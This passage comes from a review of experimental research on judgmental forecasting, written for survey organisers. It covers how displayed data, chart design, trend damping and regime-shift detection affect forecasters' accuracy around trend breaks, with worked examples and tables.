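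The main professional surveys can't be used to compare forecasters who see past data with forecasters who don't, because the organisers give recent data to every panelist. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, checked what the organisers send out. The Survey of Professional Forecasters prints the latest figure next to the boxes where panelists write their forecasts, and adds a sheet with the last four quarters. The European Central Bank's survey, the Livingston Survey and Consensus Economics also provide the latest data.

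Adam and colleagues could measure how the American panelists responded to the new figure. For most variables and horizons, the panelists adjusted their forecasts too little, and for every variable and horizon they stayed too close to their own previous forecasts. An organiser may therefore be wrong to worry that the figure on the form is anchoring these professionals. Their previous forecasts anchor them more, and on average they would do better to follow the displayed figure further. But that average covers nearly five decades of data, and the panelists could still have followed the figure too closely in the few quarters when a trend broke.

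### The same kind of trial through an inflation surge

Inflation in the United States and Europe rose sharply from 2021 after years of staying low. *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2025) gathers randomised trials from before and during this rise. In each, some households or firms saw a public figure, such as the latest inflation rate, and a control group saw nothing. Of the trials here, these come closest to testing a display across a trend break.

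In a 2018 survey of American households, researchers measured how much people's initial forecasts still affected their final ones after they saw the figure. In the control group, a one-point difference between two households' initial forecasts went with a 0.85-point difference in their final forecasts. Among households that saw the figure, it went with a difference of only about 0.2 points, so seeing the figure reduced the influence of the initial forecast by about three-quarters. That three-quarters is the weight on the trend for the simplest kind of display, which shows only a baseline value and where the extrapolation is "no change".

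| Who saw the latest inflation rate | Weight when inflation was low | Weight after it rose |
|---|---|---|
| US households | about 0.75 (2018) | about 0.25 (late 2021 and early 2022) |
| US firms | 0.73 (2019) | 0.52 (2023) |
| Italian firms | 0.45 (2012 to autumn 2021) | 0.04 (late 2021 to early 2023) |

The result for US firms is the least certain because the survey has only about 300 respondents and the drop could be chance. But results from other countries fit the pattern. In Uruguay, where inflation averaged about 8% throughout, firms didn't respond to the figures at all. In New Zealand, where inflation never exceeded 2.5% between 2014 and 2019, the weights on the figures ranged from about 0.35 to 0.95. Across all the trials, the weight was about 0.06 lower for each extra point of inflation, and the display had almost no effect once inflation reached around 11.5%.

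Weber and colleagues think people responded less to the displayed figure because they already knew it. More than 60% of euro-area households said in January 2023 that they were paying more attention to inflation than a year earlier. In a trial a few months before, those who paid close attention ignored the displayed figure, while those who paid little attention still moved their forecasts towards it. The alternative explanations fit less well, since households hadn't become more certain of their forecasts as inflation rose, and they trusted the head of the Federal Reserve about as much in 2023 as in 2014.

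A low weight in these trials means that the control group was already using the latest figure, not that the figure had stopped influencing people. As inflation rose, American households' forecasts followed their own impression of current inflation more closely. People may well have been anchored to the recent past during the surge, but the survey organisers did not cause this, and leaving out the figure would not have helped.

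The effect could depend on what information people see. The German consumers in the trial by Dräger, Lamla and Pfajfar still raised their expectations when they read about the surge, perhaps because a text gives people more to think about than a single number does.

The organiser's main worry is the period just before a break, when the series is stable and few people are watching it. The display also has the most influence then. Consider a household in a low-inflation year that guesses 4%, since American households overestimated inflation in those years. If it sees the true figure of 2% and gives it a weight of 0.75, its forecast falls to 2.5%. If inflation stays at 2%, the display cuts the error from 2 points to 0.5. If inflation jumps to 7%, the display raises the error from 3 points to 4.5. Showing the figure therefore reduces the average squared error as long as a jump of this size happens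 in fewer than one year in four.

A better-informed household gains less from seeing the past figure of 2%. If its first guess is 3%, the figure lowers its forecast to 2.25%, and showing it stops helping on average once inflation jumps more often than one year in eight. A household that starts too low, at 1%, gains from seeing the figure whether or not inflation jumps. So the case for showing the past is strongest for series that forecasters know little about. The decision hardly matters for a series already in the headlines, because most forecasters will already know the number.

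## Which stretch of the past to show, and in what kind of chart

An organiser who shows forecasters the past has to choose how far back to go, how to draw the chart and what else to mark on it. Psychologists have tested most of these choices on made-up series. They generate each series from an equation and add noise, so they know the best forecast. But in almost all of these experiments the pattern continued after the chart ended, so the results are mainly evidence about years when the trend doesn't break.

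### How much history

Theochari (2013), in *Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience*, gave 150 students line charts and asked them to forecast the next value. The charts showed 40, 20, 5, 2 or 1 data points, depending on the group. Each student forecast four kinds of series, including a steady upward trend and a seasonal cycle.

More data improved forecasts only from 5 points upwards. On three of the four kinds of series, students who saw 5 points did worse than students who saw 1. On the seasonal series, the error was highest at 2 points, and students forecast well only with the long charts, since 5 points are too few to show a 12-period cycle.

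*When does more mean worse?* (Theocharis and Harvey, 2019), the published version of these experiments, attributes the hump to a change of method. People shown one or two points forecast something close to the last value, which is crude but rarely very wrong. People shown 20 or 40 points can pick out the pattern and extend it. With about five points, neither method works well.

How well people do with a single point depends on how far ahead they have to forecast. In the first experiment they forecast one period ahead, and the steady trend rose by 5 units a period, with noise of about 4, so repeating the last value gave a small error. In a second experiment, Theochari asked 150 online participants to forecast three periods ahead. On the steady trend, people shown 40 points did reliably better than people shown 1. A baseline value alone may therefore be enough for next quarter's figure, but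 it is a poor substitute for the history when forecasting several years ahead. Errors with 20 and 40 points never differed reliably, so about twenty points seem to be enough for a simple pattern.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether showing a longer record helps. In a 2012 study that Theochari reviews, people forecast share prices from charts of 5, 10 or 15 days, and their average errors were 70.5, 55.5 and 49.7 respectively. But in the 1992 study of trendless series, Lawrence and O'Connor found errors about twice as large with 40 points as with 20. Theochari points out that some of their series were pure noise, for which the best forecast is the average. A longer record may only have given people more false patterns to find.

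A long window is dangerous when a series changes its behaviour partway through, which none of these did. For example, a series might start at 1, double every 12 months for six years and then double every 4 months for one year. It would reach 64 after six years and 512 after seven. With a measurement every four months, only three of its 22 points would come after the break.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 22 points gives a doubling time of 10.6 months, close to the old 12. A line fitted to the last year alone gives 4 months. The table shows the forecast each line gives for a year ahead.

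| Method | Forecast | If the fast pace continues (4,096) | If the old pace returns (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read off the line fitted to all seven years | 440 | 9.3 times too low | 2.3 times too low |
| Start from the latest value and apply the seven-year growth rate | 1,123 | 3.6 times too low | 1.1 times too high |
| Start from the latest value and apply the last year's growth rate | 4,096 | Exactly right | 4 times too high |

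The line fitted to all the data gives a forecast below the current value of 512. Drawing this line on the chart encourages panelists to forecast a fall in a series that has just grown eightfold. Starting the line from the latest value avoids this problem but keeps the old growth rate.

Showing only the last year of the trend assumes that the new pace will last. If the only two possible outcomes are that the fast pace continues or that it doesn't, and the organiser scores squared errors in doublings, the last year's rate has a lower expected error than the seven-year rate when the chance that the fast pace continues is above about 53%.

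The example has no noise, which makes the short window look more reliable than it would be with noisy data. Suppose each measurement is typically off by a factor of about 1.4, and the series has doubled every year without a break. An estimate of the yearly growth factor from all 22 points will usually land between 1.9 and 2.1, while an estimate from the last year's four points will usually land between 1.3 and 3.2. A long window therefore gives a more stable estimate while the trend holds, but after a break it hides the new trend by averaging it with the old one. Statisticians have rules for choosing the window, but a survey organiser can more simply show the whole record without a fitted line and keep the latest stretch easy to see.

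### Why people flatten the trends they see

In Theochari's experiments, students who saw shorter trended series also damped the trends more. Trend damping is the most familiar error in this field, and its cause matters to anyone worried about trend breaks.

Harvey and Reimers compared three explanations. The first is under-adjustment, in which people start from the last value and don't move far enough from it. The second is averaging, in which people who forecast from many charts in one session drift towards those charts' typical slope. The third is adaptation, in which people have learned from life that growth usually slows, and they allow for it.

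Flattening the trend would be a sensible habit. When researchers tested statistical forecasts on 1,001 real series, and later on 3,003, doing so made the longer-range forecasts more accurate.

Their first experiment used data from 662 people, who each saw 20 charts of 50 past values and forecast the next eight. Some people saw mostly gentle curves and others mostly steep ones, but two of the curves were the same for everyone. People forecast higher values for those two curves when the rest of their charts were steep. They also forecast above the line for curves that were already levelling off, which is the opposite of damping.

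In a second experiment, 243 people forecast straight lines and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Half the sets of charts had shallow lines, with an average slope of 2.2 pixels per period, and half had steep lines, with an average slope of 4.6. These are the average slopes of the forecasts on the noisier charts:

| True slope | Forecast slope, among shallow lines | Forecast slope, among steep lines |
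|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.20 | |
| 1.4 | 1.87 | |
| 2.2 | 2.28 | |
| 3.0 | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.15 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | | 4.89 |

In each column the forecasts drift towards the average slope of the set. For the line with slope 3.8, people forecast a slope 24% steeper when they saw it among steep lines. Under-adjustment can't explain this, since it concerns one chart at a time. The bonus didn't noticeably shrink the effect. Noise made it larger, as you would expect if people rely on general experience when the chart is hard to read.

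The same influence can arise when a survey page shows several charts. Forecasters will probably give lower forecasts for a fast-growing series if it follows four slow ones than if it appears alone, so an organiser should at least vary the order.

The third experiment tested whether averaging fully explained the earlier results. Each person saw only one chart, so there was nothing to average. The 965 people analysed still damped the straight and accelerating trends, and they again forecast slightly too much change for the levelling-off curve.

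Harvey and Reimers conclude in favour of adaptation, and I think the results do lean that way, though less firmly than they suggest.

The last result is the weak point, because it disappears if the analysis keeps the participants with extreme answers. Without it, the other results could be explained by people under-adjusting on every chart and averaging across charts when they see several. The adaptation account is also hard to refute, because nobody has separately measured what growth rate people regard as typical.

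A 1983 study by Keren, described by Harvey and Reimers, gives the account some independent support. People in Canada and Israel saw four years of exponentially rising food prices and forecast later ones. Both groups forecast too little growth, but the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, underestimated it much less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

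The reason people damp trends matters at a break because it determines which breaks they forecast badly. Extending the steepest line in the table (slope 6.2) adds about 50 pixels over eight periods, while people's damped forecasts added about 39. If growth halves just after the chart ends, the true gain is 25, and damping cuts the error from 25 to 14. If growth doubles, the true gain is 99, and damping raises the error from 50 to 60. Forecasters who expect growth to slow are therefore better prepared for a slowdown than for an acceleration. On the adaptation account, how much forecasters damp also depends on their experience of similar series, so specialists in a field where growth keeps speeding up may damp less than newcomers do.

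An easy way to reduce damping is to ask forecasters for the furthest date first. Theocharis and Harvey found in experiments that this improved accuracy, especially for the distant dates.

### Bars, lines, points and tables

In *Bars, lines and points*, Reimers and Harvey (2022) ran four online experiments with more than 4,000 participants. Each experiment had one version with rising series and one with falling series. Each participant saw one chart of 50 past sales figures and forecast the next eight.

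People who saw bars gave lower forecasts than people who saw the same numbers as a line or as separate points, whether the series was rising or falling. This added to the underestimate that damping causes for rising series, but cancelled part of the overestimate it causes for falling ones. The type of chart accounted for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in forecasts. When the series was noisy, people also added more random scatter to their forecasts with bars than with points.

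The later experiments tested why bar charts led to lower forecasts. Shading the area under the data made no consistent difference. Removing the vertical sides of the bars, which left a stepped line, raised the forecasts. When the bars hung from the top of the chart, forecasts were no longer lower than with stepped lines, and in one condition they were higher. People seem to forecast shorter bars, whichever way the bars point, perhaps because a value inside a bar looks more likely than one beyond its end.

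A smaller study had a conflicting result for falling series. Tumen and Boduroglu (2022), in *Judgmental Time Series Forecasting*, showed 120 people charts of 12 points with no title or label on the vertical axis. The table gives the average distance between people's forecasts for three periods ahead and the mean of the series. Extending the trend exactly would give about 3.4.

| Type of chart | Rising series | Falling series |
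|---|---|---|
| Line | 3.94 | 3.11 |
| Points | 3.75 | 3.09 |
| Bars | 3.04 | 2.22 |

Forecasts made from bar charts stayed closer to the mean than those made from line charts, for both rising and falling series. For falling series this made them higher, whereas Reimers and Harvey found them lower. The larger study found its effect in repeated experiments and deserves more weight, but the two studies also differed in the length of the series and in whether the numbers stood for sales. Neither gives an organiser a reason to choose bars for a trend. Whether bars would correct a known bias on falling series depends on which study is right.

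The table also bears on an old claim that people damp falling trends more than rising ones. With lines, forecasts rose more steeply than the rising trend and fell less steeply than the falling one. One simple explanation is that people placed nearly all their forecasts a little too high, which would exaggerate a rising trend and damp a falling one. Harvey and Reimers found the reverse for straight lines in their single-chart experiment, where people damped rising trends more. They also labelled identical charts "profit" for some people and "loss" for others, and the profit forecasts were higher. People may have been optimistic, or may have expected managers to act to stop losses. Forecasts can therefore depend on what a series measures as well as on its direction.

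The choice between lines and points matters most for series without a trend. Reimers and Harvey describe earlier experiments on annual hurricane counts, in which people who saw a connected line gave forecasts closer to the last value than people who saw separate points. One year's count was almost no help in predicting the next, so staying close to it was a mistake. Tumen and Boduroglu looked for the same effect and didn't find it. If the effect is real, lines would help after a lasting change of level, when the last value is the best guide, and do harm after a temporary shock.

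Graphs are a better choice than tables for series with a trend. In a 1996 comparison that Reimers and Harvey cite, people forecast these series less accurately from tables because they grossly underestimated the trend. Forecasts from tables were more accurate for series without a trend.

### Exponential growth and the vertical axis

People have particular trouble with compound growth. Harvey and Reimers found damping on most upward-bending curves, and the participants in Keren's study underestimated exponential food prices even with the exact figures in a table. Extra figures may not help. In a 1978 experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, which Theochari reviews, people saw three, five or seven numbers from an exponential series covering the same total period, and those who saw fewer forecast more accurately. Perhaps growth is easier to notice when each number is much larger than the one before,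 which would be an argument for showing yearly instead of monthly values. But the experiment covered only very short lists.

A logarithmic axis changes the task, because the forecaster has a straight line to continue instead of a curve that keeps getting steeper.

A series that has doubled every year and now stands at 32 gained 16 in the past year. Someone who sees it on a linear chart and repeats that gain each year will forecast 80 in three years' time, while continued doubling gives 256. If someone using a logarithmic chart flattened the line to 79% of its slope, as people did with the steepest noisy line in Harvey and Reimers's second experiment, they would forecast about 165. That is still too low if the doubling continues, but much closer.

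This calculation applies a result from ordinary charts to logarithmic ones, and it assumes that people read the axis correctly. Members of the public who read equal distances on a logarithmic axis as equal amounts may see a gentle, steady rise and conclude that growth is modest. Specialists are less likely to make this mistake. Stating the doubling time beside the chart would help both groups check their reading.

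The logarithmic axis has a clearer advantage once a break has happened. If the earlier series, which sped up after six years, is drawn on a linear axis 16 centimetres tall, the first six years take up the bottom 2 centimetres and the seventh takes up the other 14. An unbroken series that doubled every year would also end in a steep climb, of 8 centimetres, so a reader who saw only one of the charts could easily mistake it for the other. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, the line rises 1.8 centimetres a year for six years and then 5.3 centimetres in the seventh, so the change of slope is plain.

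A logarithmic axis helps people see compound growth, but before a trend break it can also lead them to extend that growth past the point where it stops. If the series at 32 is about to level off near 60, the forecast of 80 from the linear chart is 20 too high, and the forecast of 165 from the logarithmic chart is 105 too high.

### Other values marked on the chart

A chart usually includes numbers that aren't data, such as axis labels, gridlines and targets. In *Attractors*, Critcher and Rosenzweig tested whether such a number affects forecasts when it lies in the direction the series is moving. They call a number in that position an attractor.

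In one of their studies, 208 students saw nine days of petrol prices, learned whether the price went up or down on the tenth day, and forecast by how much. A horizontal line marked the nearest whole dollar. In some charts the line was 8 to 12 cents from the latest price, and in others the researchers shifted the same series so that the line was 20 to 24 cents away. Students forecast an average change of 5.7 cents towards the near line and 6.4 cents towards the far one, a difference of 12%. The line contained no information, since prices moved away from it as often as towards it.

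The effect also appears without a graph. When 323 American adults saw stock prices in a table with nothing marked, they still forecast a larger change if the next whole dollar was further away. Critcher and Rosenzweig argue that people judge a change by how much of the gap it closes. A rise of 5 cents seems substantial when the landmark is 15 cents away and slight when it is 45 cents away, so people need more cents to express a "medium" rise when the landmark is further away. In another study, people were less affected by the landmark if they had decided how large a given change seemed before it appeared.

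In ordinary anchoring, a number keeps the forecast close to it, whereas here the anchor is the last value and a distant landmark weakens its effect. A landmark is a poor way to offset damping, because the push would depend on where the mark fell and would continue after the trend had flattened. The petrol and stock forecasts also looked only one day ahead, so the 12% may not apply to forecasts several years ahead.

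A reference line on a chart is most likely to skew forecasts when it marks a milestone that people may treat as a target, such as one working month on a chart of the METR time horizon, far above the latest value, or human level on a chart of test scores. Such a line could raise forecasts even among people who consider it irrelevant to the next twelve months. If the milestone isn't part of the question, leaving the line off is safest. If it is, the organiser can randomise which panelists see the line and measure how much it changes their forecasts.

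## How people forecast when the break is already in the chart

Nearly all the charts described so far ended before anything unusual happened. Many writers have expected people to beat statistical models once a break is on the chart, because a person can notice that circumstances have changed and drop a pattern that no longer applies. In *Judgemental forecasting in times of change*, O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993) tested that idea on ten series covering five kinds of discontinuity and two levels of random noise.

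O'Connor and colleagues found that people forecast significantly worse than simple statistical models, both in the period containing the discontinuity and in the stable period after it. The mistake they describe is changing forecasts in response to random movements as if they were meaningful, rather than sticking to the old pattern. People overreacted most in the noisier series.

Reacting to noise makes forecasts less accurate even when the new level is clear. Suppose a series has settled at 130 and varies randomly around that level with a standard deviation of 10. Forecasting 130 every time gives an expected squared error of 100. Repeating the latest value doubles that to 200, because the noise in the latest value adds to the noise in the next one.

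Using real business series, Sanders and Ritzman (1991) concluded in *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts* that judgement was better than statistical methods at estimating the size, start and length of a temporary change, but worse when nothing was changing. A simple rule for switching between the two reduced errors significantly. People who know a business may hear about a strike or promotion before it appears in the figures, which could explain part of the difference. The study covered temporary changes, not lasting breaks. De Baets and Harvey (2018), in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, later compared kinds of statistical help for forecasting with temporary disturbances.

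*Metaforecasting. Ways of improving forecasting accuracy and usefulness* describes people as swinging "between ignoring and overreacting" when a pattern changes. This is consistent with both results but doesn't predict which mistake people will make. Predicting that requires a task in which the right amount of reaction is known.

### A task with a known right answer

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tests how people judge whether a lasting change has occurred, a problem companies face in decisions such as the following two. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method and put significant resources into it, but the industry never made the shift. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market.

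In the task, a computer draws coloured balls from one of two bins, which stand for two regimes. The red bin holds mostly red balls and the blue bin mostly blue ones. Every round starts with the red bin. Before each draw, there is a fixed chance that the computer switches to the blue bin, and once it has switched it never goes back. Participants know this chance and the mix of balls in each bin, but they can't see which bin is in use. They see ten balls, one at a time, and after each ball they state the chance that the computer has switched.

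Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. It is easiest to write in odds, meaning the chance that the switch has happened divided by the chance that it hasn't. After a blue ball,

new odds = d × (old odds + q) / (1 − q)

where q is the chance of a switch before each draw, and d is how many times more likely a blue ball is from the blue bin than from the red one. After a red ball, one divides by d instead of multiplying. The part with q allows for the possibility that the computer switched just before this draw.

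When the bins are 90% one colour, d is 9. If the computer switches 10% of the time, one blue ball raises the odds from 0 to 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1, which is a 50% chance that the regime has changed. When the bins are 60% one colour, d is 1.5. If the computer switches 1% of the time, one blue ball raises the odds from 0 to only 1.5 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.015, which is a 1.5% chance.

| Blue balls in a row from the start | 10% switch chance, 9-to-1 signals | 1% switch chance, 1.5-to-1 signals |
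|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 92% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 99% | 6.8% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 55% |

In the stable, noisy setting, a participant should see nine blue balls in a row before thinking a switch more likely than not.

Forecasters face the same problem with a chart, though less neatly. The invented series described earlier ran 100, 110, 120, 130, and would have reached 140 next if the trend had held, or 132 if growth had slowed to 2 per period. Suppose the next figure is 132. If figures normally scatter around their line with a standard deviation of 3.8, that figure is about nine times as likely after a slowdown as without one. If the standard deviation is 9, it is only about 1.5 times as likely. The same point can therefore justify a 50% chance of a break or a 1.5% chance, depending on how noisy the series is and how often such series break.

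### Reacting to the signal and neglecting the system

Massey and Wu expected people to focus on the balls and give too little thought to the two background numbers, a tendency they called system neglect. Someone who reacts in much the same way in every setting will react too little where signals are clear and switches are common, and too much where signals are noisy and switches are rare.

The idea came from earlier work by Griffin and Tversky on how people judge evidence. If a coin lands either 70% heads or 70% tails, four heads in five tosses feels like stronger evidence that it favors heads than 32 heads in 60. It is weaker, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is 3 in the short run and 4 in the long one. People respond to how striking the evidence looks and neglect how much of it there is or how reliable it is.

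In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago played 18 rounds each, with switch chances from 2% to 20% and signal strengths from 1.5-to-1 to 9-to-1. They earned more the closer their stated chances were to the truth. They generally underreacted. After a blue ball, the typical participant raised the stated chance by 8.4 percentage points, while the correct increase under Bayes' rule was 15.8.

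People fell short of the justified change by 11.5 points in the clearest, least stable setting and by 3.4 points in the noisiest, most stable one, a difference in the direction Massey and Wu predicted. These averages support the prediction less strongly than they seem to, because people made about half of the justified change in the clear setting and about 40% of it in the noisy one.

The second experiment is more convincing because Massey and Wu chose sequences for which different settings led to the same correct answer. With a 5% switch chance and 1.5-to-1 signals, three red balls followed by three blue ones give a 41% chance of a switch. With a 15% switch chance and 4-to-1 signals, the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red also gives about 41%. A participant who used all the information would give the same answer in both cases. Instead, people tended to overestimate the chance of a switch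 when the balls looked suggestive but the setting was stable and noisy, and to underestimate it when the balls looked less suggestive but the setting was unstable and the signals were clear. Of the 32 participants, 29 showed this pattern in most of their comparisons.

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct answer. This task is closer to ordinary forecasting, and the students changed their predictions too often. They did so 16.1% of the time, compared with 11.3% for an ideal player.

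Massey and Wu also calculated the true chance that the regime had changed when each student first predicted blue. It averaged only 11% in the noisiest and most stable setting, while in the clearest and least stable setting students waited until it was 90%.

An ideal player predicts blue as soon as the chance passes 50%. Both figures are far from 50%, but the 90% exaggerates the delay, because with a 20% switch chance and 9-to-1 signals, a single blue ball raises the chance that the next ball comes from the blue bin from below 50% to about 75%. Students in that setting were a little slow, and some waited for a second blue ball, while students in the noisy setting were very early.

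### From coloured balls to sales figures

Forecasters in surveys predict quantities rather than colours, and real series can shift a little at any time. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) applied the idea to this setting. Students forecast demand for a product period by period, while the experimenters controlled both temporary shocks, which affected a single period, and permanent shocks, which changed the level of demand from then on.

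If c is the size of the permanent shocks and n the size of the temporary ones, the best forecaster corrects a fixed share of the last error each time:

best share = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n²

With no permanent shocks, W is 0 and the best share is 0, since every surprise is noise. When permanent and temporary shocks are equally large, the best share is 0.62. When permanent shocks are four times as large as temporary ones, W is 16 and the best share is 0.94, since nearly all of each surprise will last.

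*Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes replications of the two most informative settings at the University of Texas at Dallas and the University of Michigan, with 274 students in all. The table shows the share of their last forecast error that students corrected.

| Setting | Best share | Original students | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
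| No permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Permanent shocks four times the temporary ones | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Suppose a student forecasts 500 and demand turns out to be 520. In the stable setting the next forecast should stay at 500, but on average the original students would raise it by about 8. In the unstable setting it should rise by about 19, and they would raise it by 14.

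The fitted equations show that students in the stable setting also moved each forecast 30% to 55% of the way back towards about 500 before the next period, so one surprise didn't make their forecasts drift far. Even so, Kremer and colleagues found that misjudged reactions reduced accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones.

### Practice helps a little

In Massey and Wu's experiments, the setting changed from round to round, which gave people little chance to learn any one setting. In *Learning to detect change* (2025), Li, Massey and Wu assigned each of 240 students to a single setting for 20 rounds. After every round, they showed the students whether a switch had happened and, if so, when.

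System neglect weakened over the rounds but persisted. In the last four rounds, 40 of the 48 comparisons between settings still differed in the direction it predicts. In a 2013 draft, Li and colleagues reported that average earnings rose from 84.2% of an ideal player's in the first four rounds to 86.6% in the last four. The published analysis, which compared each round with the ideal player, found no reliable improvement overall. People improved mainly where signals were clearest.

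Li and colleagues suggest this happens because feedback can mislead, since the rule that works best on one sequence may lose money on others. They tested simple rules that add a fixed number of points to the stated chance after a blue ball and add or subtract a fixed number after a red ball. In one clear and stable setting, they took the best rule for one sequence and applied it to the others, where it earned an average of 76 cents a round, close to the maximum of 80. In a setting with 3-to-1 signals and a 10% switch chance, the best rule for one sequence earned anywhere from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents on the others.

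These students had fast, unambiguous feedback. Someone who answers a yearly survey sees one outcome per question, months later, and isn't told whether the regime changed. So experience on forecasting panels probably reduces system neglect less than 20 rounds in a laboratory did.

### Why do people treat different settings alike?

Wang, Wu and Wu, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the ball task while scanning the brains of 30 people. Their conditions included both cases worked out above. From each person's answers, they estimated the switch chance and signal strength that person was acting on. The averages show how much less these estimates varied across conditions than the true values did.

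| What participants knew | What they acted on |
|---|---|
| 1% switch chance | 3.7% |
| 5% switch chance | 5.2% |
| 10% switch chance | 6.5% |
| 1.5-to-1 signals | 2.0-to-1 |
| 3-to-1 signals | 2.3-to-1 |
| 9-to-1 signals | 3.5-to-1 |

Putting these averages into Bayes' rule gives a reaction to one blue ball of about 7% in the stable, noisy case, where 1.5% is right, and about 20% in the unstable, clear case, where 50% is right.

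People who were worst at judging the chance of a regime change were not especially likely to misjudge the signals. In the brain scans, sensitivity to signal noise also showed up in a different network from sensitivity to how often the regime changed. A forecaster may therefore be too ready to believe in breaks yet read noise quite well, or the reverse.

In a review that *eLife* published of the study by Wang and colleagues, a reviewer agreed that people distinguish too little between settings but suggested several possible causes besides neglect. People may pull every number they hear towards the average of the numbers in the experiment, which would also turn 1%, 5% and 10% into something like 4%, 5% and 7%. Some may ignore the stated numbers altogether. Others may move their answers towards 50% because they dislike sounding certain, or may discount extreme probabilities. People also find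 it hard to reason about evidence presented as percentages.

Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 experiments had dealt with most of this. That is fair for answers shaded towards 50%, because students who only predicted a colour, without stating a probability, still showed the pattern. It is less fair for the pull towards an average. Matching the sequences, as Massey and Wu did, keeps the right answer constant but doesn't stop people from mentally blending the settings.

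The later learning experiment is better evidence on that point because each student met only one setting and so had no other settings in the session to average across. System neglect still appeared, though somewhat less strongly than in 2005. Harvey and Reimers similarly found that trend damping persisted when each person saw a single chart. People may start with a typical rate of change from ordinary life and adjust it too little for the case at hand. The mistakes are the same whether or not that counts as neglect, so an organiser can predict them without deciding.

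### Treating a passing surprise as permanent

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) studied overreaction in series that never break, running experiments with more than 1,600 people. Each series varied around a fixed average of zero. The researchers set its persistence, the share of any deviation from the average that carries over to the next period. After a value 50 above average, a forecaster should expect the next to be 10 above average if persistence is 0.2, and 40 above if it is 0.8.

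Participants saw 40 past values, then forecast for 40 rounds and were paid for accuracy. Afrouzi and colleagues used how these forecasts moved with the latest value to calculate the persistence that participants were in effect assuming.

| True persistence | Persistence people assumed | Best forecast after a value of 50 | Forecast people's assumption implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 10 | 31 |
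| 0.4 | 0.77 | 20 | 38.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 40 | 45.5 |

People noticed that some series were more persistent than others, but they overestimated the persistence of all of them, especially the least persistent ones. So they overreacted most in series where surprises faded fastest. They also overreacted more when forecasting further ahead.

Neither the long display nor statistical training kept forecasters from overestimating persistence. In one experiment with 204 MIT undergraduates, a randomly chosen group was told exactly what type of process produced the numbers. When the true persistence was 0.2, that group assumed 0.65 and the others assumed 0.56. The difference could be due to chance, but the informed group was further from the true value.

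On a survey chart, this mistake looks like seeing a change of level too soon, with the forecaster carrying most of a single high value forward. The same habit does no harm when the level really has shifted for good, because the latest value is then close to the best forecast. A forecast near the latest value is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has understood the series.

Researchers disagree about why forecasters overreact. In their 2020 working paper, Afrouzi and colleagues proposed that people use past information imperfectly, even when it is on the screen. Other theories hold that people are overconfident in their own information, or that they overestimate the probability of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, designed an experiment to test these two theories against the explanation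 that people simply misjudge how persistent a series is.

In *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, a forerunner of the persistence experiments, Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018) found that people both extrapolated recent movements too far and stuck too closely to their own earlier forecasts. Extrapolation was the much stronger effect.

### Too late or too soon

Organisers usually display noisy series in which real breaks are rare, and with these, forecasters more often make the mistake of seeing a new trend too soon. They typically make the opposite mistake, staying with the old trend, when the break is large compared with the noise or when that kind of series breaks often.

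In the earlier example, a figure of 132 arrived where the old trend gave 140. The next value should be 150 if the trend holds and 134 if growth has slowed. In the clear, unstable case, the chance of a break is 50%, which justifies a forecast of 142, but people act as if it were 20% and forecast 147. In the noisy, stable case, the right forecast is just under 150, and people act as if the chance were 7% and forecast 149. Reacting late therefore puts the forecast off by about 5 points, and reacting too early by about 1. But late reactions matter only around an actual break, whereas a calm series gives people fresh noise to react to every period. This is presumably why Kremer and colleagues found the larger loss in calm series.

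A change of slope is harder to identify because the evidence builds up unevenly. In the noisy version of the series, with a standard deviation of 9 and a 1% chance of a break each period, if the next three figures are 132, 134 and 136, exactly on the slower path, the chance that the trend has broken is about 1.5% after the first figure, 10% after the second and 78% after the third. A forecaster whose estimates rise in even steps, say 10%, 20% and 30%, overestimates the chance of a break at first and greatly underestimates it by the third figure.

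None of these laboratory tasks put a change of slope into a growing series with known odds, so that last calculation is an extrapolation from their findings. It suggests that an organiser should count the points since the apparent break before suspecting either overreaction or underreaction. A panel that has moved its forecasts sharply after one odd point has probably overreacted. If several points in a row have departed from the old line in the same direction and the panel's forecasts are still close to that line, they have probably moved too little.

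## What to ask for and show beside the trend

A forecaster who sees a chart and a single answer box has nowhere to record a suspicion that the trend is about to change. The organiser can ask extra questions about this, or show other information next to the chart. The evidence for showing extra information is better, because some experiments on it measured accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that the extra questions make forecasts more accurate.

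### Forecasts for stated scenarios

A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event or scenario happens. To collect one, the organiser describes a few scenarios that together cover every possibility, asks forecasters how likely each is, and asks them to forecast the quantity in each scenario and overall.

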